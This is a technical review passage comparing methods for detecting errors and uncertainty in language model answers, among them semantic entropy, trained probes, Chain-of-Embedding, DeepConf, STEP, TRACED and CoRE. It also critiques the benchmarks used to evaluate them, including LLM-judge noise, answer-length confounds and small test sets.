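G-NLL, the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, overtakes semantic entropy under favourable marking. The fairer count puts G-NLL third, which is to the credit of its three inventors, who all co-wrote the paper. SentenceSAR comes second. It starts from the entropy over several sampled answers and lowers it when they are similar in meaning. The percentages in the first column are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy would then lead by nine combinations to six, too few to settle which method is better.

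Results from a single judge are also noisy. Changing the judging model, its prompt or its random sampling made a method's AUROC vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or roughly ±0.08 at 95% confidence. Many published gains are much smaller than that. Some of the noise cancels when two methods are compared on the same marks, but a judge whose errors favour one method can still change their ranking. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Judging every answer in the study cost about $40, so using several judges is affordable.

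Judges can also fail altogether when a task has many right answers. COLLIE, for example, asks for text that obeys constraints, so two completely different passages can both be right, and a judge that compares the answer with one reference tends to reject valid passages. Only the largest judges, with a prompt rewritten for the task, ranked the uncertainty methods even somewhat like the exact checker, a program that tests the constraints. Such a program, or unit tests for code, is better than a judge wherever one exists. EigenScore did well on code marked by unit tests, so its success does not come only from marking answers by their overlap with a reference.

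### One benchmark for sixteen detectors

In *OpenHalDet* (June 2026), Li, Fang and colleagues give the broadest comparison using judge-based marks. They ran 16 detectors on the same answers on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. GPT-4o-mini marked every answer, and they left out refusals. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the detectors on the four main models.

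| Detector | Trained on marks | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND | yes | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| P(True) | no | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |

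A trained probe beat the best untrained method by 0.04 to 0.06 on every model. The same pattern held on Llama-3.3-70B, which Li and colleagues tested on seven datasets. MIND averaged 0.80, P(True) 0.74, perplexity 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.62.

Access to hidden states did not guarantee a good score. Li and colleagues group the detectors into those that read only text, those that also use probabilities, and those that read internal states. The last two groups' averages were within about 0.01 of each other on all four models, because several internal-state methods did poorly. One of them, ICR Probe, averaged only about 0.6, although it was trained on the same marks as SAPLMA.

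The probes' lead applies to tasks like those they were trained on. Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on 20% of the same dataset. The same judge marked the answers for both. Most of the probes' advantage could disappear on a new task, as it did in the transfer tests by Azizian and colleagues, and some of it may come from learning the judge's biases.

Semantic entropy's poor results are harder to accept. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.709 in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.832 in Janiak and colleagues' tests, while perplexity scored 0.910 and 0.789 respectively. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the judge can't explain the reversal. Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten, grouped them with a different entailment model and used different prompts, all of which can affect the scores even when answers are marked more fairly.

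This benchmark's main results also include no AUROC below 0.5, even for detectors that score near chance. The coding set HumanEval leaves only about 33 answers for testing, so some scores should have fallen below 0.5 by luck alone. The weakest detectors are therefore probably even weaker than their reported scores suggest. The benchmark has no length baseline and doesn't test CoE.

### Does exact match protect Chain-of-Embedding?

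Wang and colleagues marked responses by matching only the final answer, so the amount of reasoning before it did not directly affect the mark. This removes the direct effect of length on marking that gave answer length an AUROC of 0.908 on Mistral.

Length and marks are still linked in two weaker ways. Responses that reached the token limit had no final answer to match, so the longest responses were likely to be marked wrong. Exact match can also reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", or miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. These errors would distort CoE's AUROC if they were more common in responses of a certain length or style.

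Even if answers were marked without error, answer length could still predict mistakes, because hard mathematics problems need longer solutions and produce more errors. CoE would then have to predict mistakes better than a token count does to justify reading every layer of the network.

There is a simple reason to expect CoE to depend on length. Suppose that at one layer all tokens share a movement of length $m$, and that each token also has its own independent movement of typical length $s$. After averaging over $T$ tokens, the expected squared length of the step is

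$$m^2 + \frac{s^2}{T}$$

With $m = 1$ and $s = 10$, the step is about 1.41 long for a response of 100 tokens and 1.12 for one of 400. The longer response's step is about 20% shorter, although the shared movement is the same. CoE-C, the more reliable of the two CoE scores, treats short steps as a sign of error. If wrong responses are longer, it would rank some answers correctly only because of their length.

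The real effect could be much smaller, because neighbouring tokens don't move independently. Dividing each step by the distance between the path's endpoints would also cancel part of the effect, since averaging shrinks that distance too.

The original experiments had no length baseline, and none of the four evaluation studies discussed here tests CoE. The later re-test by Srey and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because its strict word-overlap marking of short answers could itself penalise extra words.

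Researchers could easily test whether response length explains CoE's results. They could sort the responses to one dataset into groups of similar length and compute CoE's AUROC within each group, as Eusebi and colleagues did for maximum probability. CoE-C averaged 0.752 on mathematics in the original tests. Length would not be the explanation if the AUROC stayed near that level within the groups, but it would account for most of the result if the AUROC fell towards 0.5.

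## Whether the signals work on long chains of reasoning

Response length matters even more for reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote more than 7,000 tokens per question on average. Output probabilities remain useful on chains this long, especially for choosing among many solutions to one problem. Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), which follows averaged hidden states from layer to layer, scored AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.67 on reasoning models. Methods that follow hidden states from one part of the reasoning to the next scored 0.71 to 0.79. But the best of these methods trains on labeled answers, and several may partly measure response length.

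### What thousands of tokens change

Averaging entropy over all tokens dilutes the few that matter, especially in a long chain. If 100 tokens out of 7,000 have an entropy of 1.5 nats and the rest have 0.05, the mean is only 0.07.

High entropy is also harder to interpret. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links repeated low-confidence tokens such as "wait" and "think again" to later errors. But a model may also produce such tokens just before it finds a better method. *CoRE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that abrupt changes in the hidden state often coincide with exploration, as when a model wrote "Alternatively, if I had used polar form".

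Sampling long chains also takes a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues report that majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 68% to 82%, but this took 511 extra solutions per question and 100 million extra tokens.

Reasoning may make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compares instruction-tuned and reasoning models of the same size and architecture. Reasoning improved precision and calibration but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. The higher precision statistically explained the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant further effect on it. Perhaps reasoning removes the errors that are easy to detect and leaves the ones the model makes confidently.

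Reading the model's confidence early doesn't solve these problems, because on some tasks the early hidden states hold almost no usable information about the answer. Xu and colleagues trained small adapters to predict the final answer from hidden states at each point in the chain. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. With Qwen3-32B, two digits before the end of the count, the adapter's probability for the final answer was 0.51, close to chance. One digit later, it was 0.94.

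### Scoring only the least certain tokens

Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce dilution by averaging only the 100 least certain positions in each chain. Across eight question sets with Qwen3-32B, this raised the mean AUROC of perplexity from 0.72 to 0.78 and that of token entropy from 0.72 to 0.75.

Entropy had a smaller gain overall, improving from 0.77 to 0.90 on Zebra, a set of logic puzzles, but falling from 0.92 to 0.70 on MATH. Perplexity barely changed on MATH, so the best way to combine token scores depends on both the score and the task.

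This remedy also makes the score depend on length again. The 100 highest entropies in a 20,000-token chain will usually be higher than those in a 2,000-token chain, even if the model is equally uncertain throughout both. If wrong chains are longer, some of the improvement could come from their length.

### Deep Think with Confidence

Fu and colleagues use confidence to decide which of many sampled solutions, or traces, should count towards the final answer. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence score for each token position:

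$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. Higher values mean more confidence, because when one token dominates, the others have very low probabilities. With $k=4$, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.46, while four equal probabilities give 1.39.

The formula can overstate certainty when only two tokens are plausible. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, followed by two of one in a million, give a score of 7.26, so this close choice looks more certain than the case where one token has 97%.

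DeepConf averages these values over overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, then scores a trace by its lowest window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens (the "tail"). A window this long can reveal a stretch of low confidence but not a single wrong token. The right length depends on the task. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reran DeepConf on school mathematics and cut the window to 64 tokens because the solutions were shorter.

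In the offline version, the model finishes all its traces. DeepConf keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and each remaining trace votes for its answer with a weight equal to its confidence. The online version saves tokens by stopping weak traces early:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces, and DeepConf sets a threshold from their lowest-window scores. The aggressive setting would keep only the top 10% of these traces.
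2. The model starts more traces. DeepConf stops any trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
3. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME and HMMT, another mathematics contest. The offline column keeps the 10% of traces with the most confident tails. The online columns use the aggressive setting.

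| Model | Contest | One trace | Majority of 512 | DeepConf, offline | DeepConf, online | Tokens saved online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 76% |

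The token savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are not. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged results over 64 runs, but these runs used the same problems and pool of traces. The main danger of strict filtering is that the most confident traces can reach the same wrong answer, as the drop in accuracy on HMMT with GPT-OSS-120B shows.

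Dropping traces affects accuracy much more than weighting them. When Fu and colleagues kept every trace and weighted each by its average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of an ordinary majority vote in all 14 combinations of model and test. Their main table doesn't combine this whole-trace average with filtering, so it can't show how much measuring confidence over windows adds.

DeepConf compares solutions to the same question, whereas AUROC is usually measured across different questions. A score therefore can't do well in DeepConf just by tracking how hard each question is. But DeepConf's results don't show whether a user should trust the winning answer.

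### STEP and the probability of the final answer

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, ask how strongly a model favours its eventual answer at each stage of its reasoning. They cut the finished chain after step $i$, append "Final Answer:" and read the logits of the answer options. A softmax over only those options gives a probability $q_i^*$ for the answer the model finally chose. The recommended score gives later steps more weight:

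$$\text{STEP} = \sum_{i} w_i\, q_i^*, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\beta i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta j/T}}$$

$T$ is the number of steps, and $\beta$ controls how much extra weight late steps get in the score. Suppose one chain has step probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, and another has 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.45. Both average 0.66, but with $\beta=5$ the first chain scores 0.90 and the second 0.49.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, both instruction-tuned, on four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, Belebele and ARC-Challenge. These are the average AUROCs:

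| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, later steps weighted | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| STEP, plain average | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Share of steps that favour the final answer | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CoE-R | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CoE-C | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Token entropy | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.50 |

STEP's lead over entropy is very large, but the comparison favours STEP because entropy averages over every token of the explanation. A stronger baseline would be the probability of the chosen letter after the last step. With five steps and $\beta=10$, the last step has 86% of the weight, and Yu and colleagues found that performance levelled off when $\beta$ was around 5 to 10. The final probability alone might therefore do nearly as well as STEP.

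These chains were also short, which is a more important limitation for reasoning models. The prompt specified "a few statements", and the chains typically averaged fewer than ten steps. On tasks like the digit count, the probability of the answer might stay near chance until the end, even in a correct chain. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring exact computation may not benefit. STEP also needs a fixed list of answers and access to their logits, so it doesn't apply directly to open-ended questions.

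### Across layers or across reasoning

In a long response, every token has a hidden state at every layer. CoE follows these states from layer to layer and does not capture the order of the reasoning. The alternative is to stay at one layer and follow the states from early tokens to late ones.

Bi, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Kinetics*, keep the path across layers but add two terms:

$$E = \sum_i (\tau_i + \kappa_i) - \gamma H$$

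The step length $\tau_i$ is the basic measure in CoE, and $\kappa_i$ is the size of the difference between one step and the previous one. Bi and colleagues divide both by the distance between the path's endpoints and subtract the output entropy $H$, scaled by a constant $\gamma$. They tested seven reasoning models with from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and report better results than those from CoE, entropy and perplexity.

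Those gains did not carry over well to a later test on two of the same question sets and four new ones. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoT-Kinetics averaged 0.65 on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and 0.55 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With the second model, it scored only 0.31 on Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) suggests a possible reason: models differ in how much change occurs across layers and in the stages of reasoning at which that change is largest.

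### Net movement and wandering

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, follow the path across reasoning instead. They cut the chain into $N$ segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment. At each layer, $u$ is the vector from the first segment to the last, and $v_n$ is the change from segment $n-1$ to segment $n$. Three scores describe the path:

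$$\text{Net} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{N} \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v_n\rVert \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos(v_n,u)$$

The final scores are averages over the layers. Right answers tended to follow more direct paths, with more net movement and better alignment but less cumulative movement. CoE associates long paths with right answers, but it measures movement between layers, so the two findings don't conflict.

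Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters on science questions (GPQA), AIME 2025 and route-planning problems. Average AUROCs were 0.71 for net movement, 0.74 for cumulative movement with its sign reversed, and 0.73 for alignment. They also used these scores to accept a trace early if it scored well, instead of always voting over five traces. This cut token use by 48% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average, although they needed marked answers to set the threshold.

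Length could partly explain all three results. Cumulative movement grows with every segment, and net movement is divided by the number of segments. Alignment also falls with length if the path is random. For $n$ independent steps of equal size in a high-dimensional space, the typical cosine between one step and the whole path is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four steps and 0.2 for 25.

Choosing the shortest of five answers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average compared with voting, so length was a poor guide to choosing between answers to the same question. Length could still help predict errors across different questions.

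Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, observed this confound in AI agents working over many turns of conversation. Failed attempts were systematically longer, and longer hidden-state paths accumulate more variance whether or not the attempt succeeds. They therefore compared hidden states at matching turns. In all six combinations of task and model, the paths of failed attempts reversed direction more on average, but the difference in mean cosine was only 0.03 to 0.15.

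### TRACED

TRACED, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, follows the last layer's hidden state from token to token. It first weights the hidden states by their effect on the output logits. It then uses marked answers to find eight directions in which right and wrong reasoning move most differently. In this smaller space, $z_t$ is the state at token $t$, $v_t$ is the step that leads to it, and $a_t$ is the change from that step to the next. TRACED computes two features:

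$$M = \frac{1}{T}\lVert z_T - z_0\rVert \qquad K = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_t \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v_t\rVert^2\lVert a_t\rVert^2-(v_t\cdot a_t)^2}}{\lVert v_t\rVert^3}$$

$T$ is now the number of tokens, $M$ measures progress, and $K$ measures curvature. TRACED fits one normal distribution to the features of right answers and another to those of wrong answers, then computes which group a new answer is more likely to belong to.

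Jiang and colleagues interpret high curvature as a "hesitation loop", in which the model switches between exploring and reflecting. The formula only partly fits this interpretation. A step of (1, 0) followed by a step of (0, 1) gives a curvature of 1, but the same step followed by (−1, 0), a complete reversal, gives 0. Halving every step would also double the curvature, so $K$ partly measures how small the steps are.

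Progress also depends on length. Jiang and colleagues found that the distance from start to finish grew roughly as $T^{0.82}$ for right answers and $T^{0.53}$ for wrong ones. $M$ is this distance divided by $T$, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens lowers it by about 22% for right answers and 48% for wrong ones. TRACED did about equally well on problems that need few, several or many essential steps (0.75 to 0.78 on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B). This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the number of essential steps is not the number of tokens a model writes.

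The tests covered two reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-tuned models on six datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA, GPQA, Social IQA and a set about the morals of fables. TRACED averaged 0.79 on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and 0.75 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A linear probe, which also trains on answers marked right or wrong, averaged 0.76 and 0.73. Following the path therefore gives TRACED an advantage of about 0.03, much less than its lead over untrained scores.

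Even that small lead is uncertain. On MATH with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, six of the seven competing methods have AUROCs that are exact multiples of 1/64, as they would be with eight right and eight wrong answers. If the test set was that small, an AUROC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.13.

### CoRE and repeated reasoning

Li and colleagues proposed Chain-of-Reasoning Embedding (CoRE) in July 2025. Despite the similar name, it doesn't follow CoE's path across layers. It takes the last layer's hidden state $h_t$ at the end of each reasoning step and combines the length and direction of the change to the next step:

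$$z_t = \lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert\,(1-\cos(h_t,h_{t+1}))$$

$z_t$ is a single number that is large when the hidden state moves far and changes direction. Repetitive reasoning produces a repeating pattern in $z_t$. A sequence such as 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 matches itself perfectly after a shift of two steps.

The detector takes the last 32 steps and computes the correlation between that sequence and copies of it shifted by one to eight steps. If the highest correlation is at least 0.7 and the shift that produces it stays stable for eight steps, the detector ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer.

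| Model | Question set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CoRE | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 2,857 | 1,906 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 92.3% | 90.8% | 597 | 420 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 9,605 | 7,235 |

The shorter chains are useful in practice, but the ten-point improvement on AIME amounts to only three problems. Li and colleagues also appear to have chosen the detector's settings using test questions. The best setting in their sensitivity analysis produces chains averaging 1,906 tokens, the same average as in the main MATH-500 result for the 7B model.

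CoRE doesn't give each answer an uncertainty score, and Li and colleagues report no AUROC. Their results support using CoRE to detect loops and stop the reasoning early. CoRE can't flag wrong answers that a model reaches without looping.

### CoE, entropy and perplexity on reasoning models

Three of these studies report AUROCs for the older scores on reasoning models. The values from Jiang and colleagues are averages over their six question sets.

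| Study and model | CoE | Token entropy | Perplexity | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues, three models of about 14B | 0.58 (length), 0.67 (angle) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.79 (trained) |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.75 (trained) |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | not tested | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 (entropy), 0.78 (perplexity) |

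CoE matches or beats entropy wherever both appear, but it did not always do so in the re-test by Srey and colleagues, which used other models and mostly shorter answers. Yu and colleagues also found that CoE beat entropy on short chains. However, on MMLU with Llama-3-8B, they measured 0.59 for CoE-R and 0.54 for CoE-C, below the 0.64 and 0.63 in the original experiments. CoE seems to beat entropy in some settings, but its advantage is smaller than first reported.

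The studies disagree most about entropy. Vilas and colleagues measured it only at the first token after "Final Answer:", when a long chain may already have determined the answer. When the answer is a route, that token is only part of it. Xu and colleagues averaged entropy over the whole chain, but their 0.68 on GPQA is also well above the 0.49 and 0.56 that Jiang and colleagues report, so differences in models and test sets probably matter too.

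In these comparisons, only Xu and colleagues adapted entropy or perplexity to long chains, which they did by selecting weak tokens. Vilas and colleagues reversed the sign of cumulative movement after finding that it fell as accuracy rose, but they don't describe doing the same for entropy, which would change its 0.44 to 0.56. They also computed CoE's length and angle within each 500-token segment and then averaged them, so they did not test the original CoE-R and CoE-C scores.

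All the models in these experiments have public weights, so none of the results covers a model whose hidden states are closed to outsiders. CoE, CoRE and TRACED can't run on such a model without the developer's help. DeepConf could, if the service returned the top log-probabilities for every token of the reasoning. Only the DeepConf experiments used the newest model, GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. TRACED's newest model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from July 2025.
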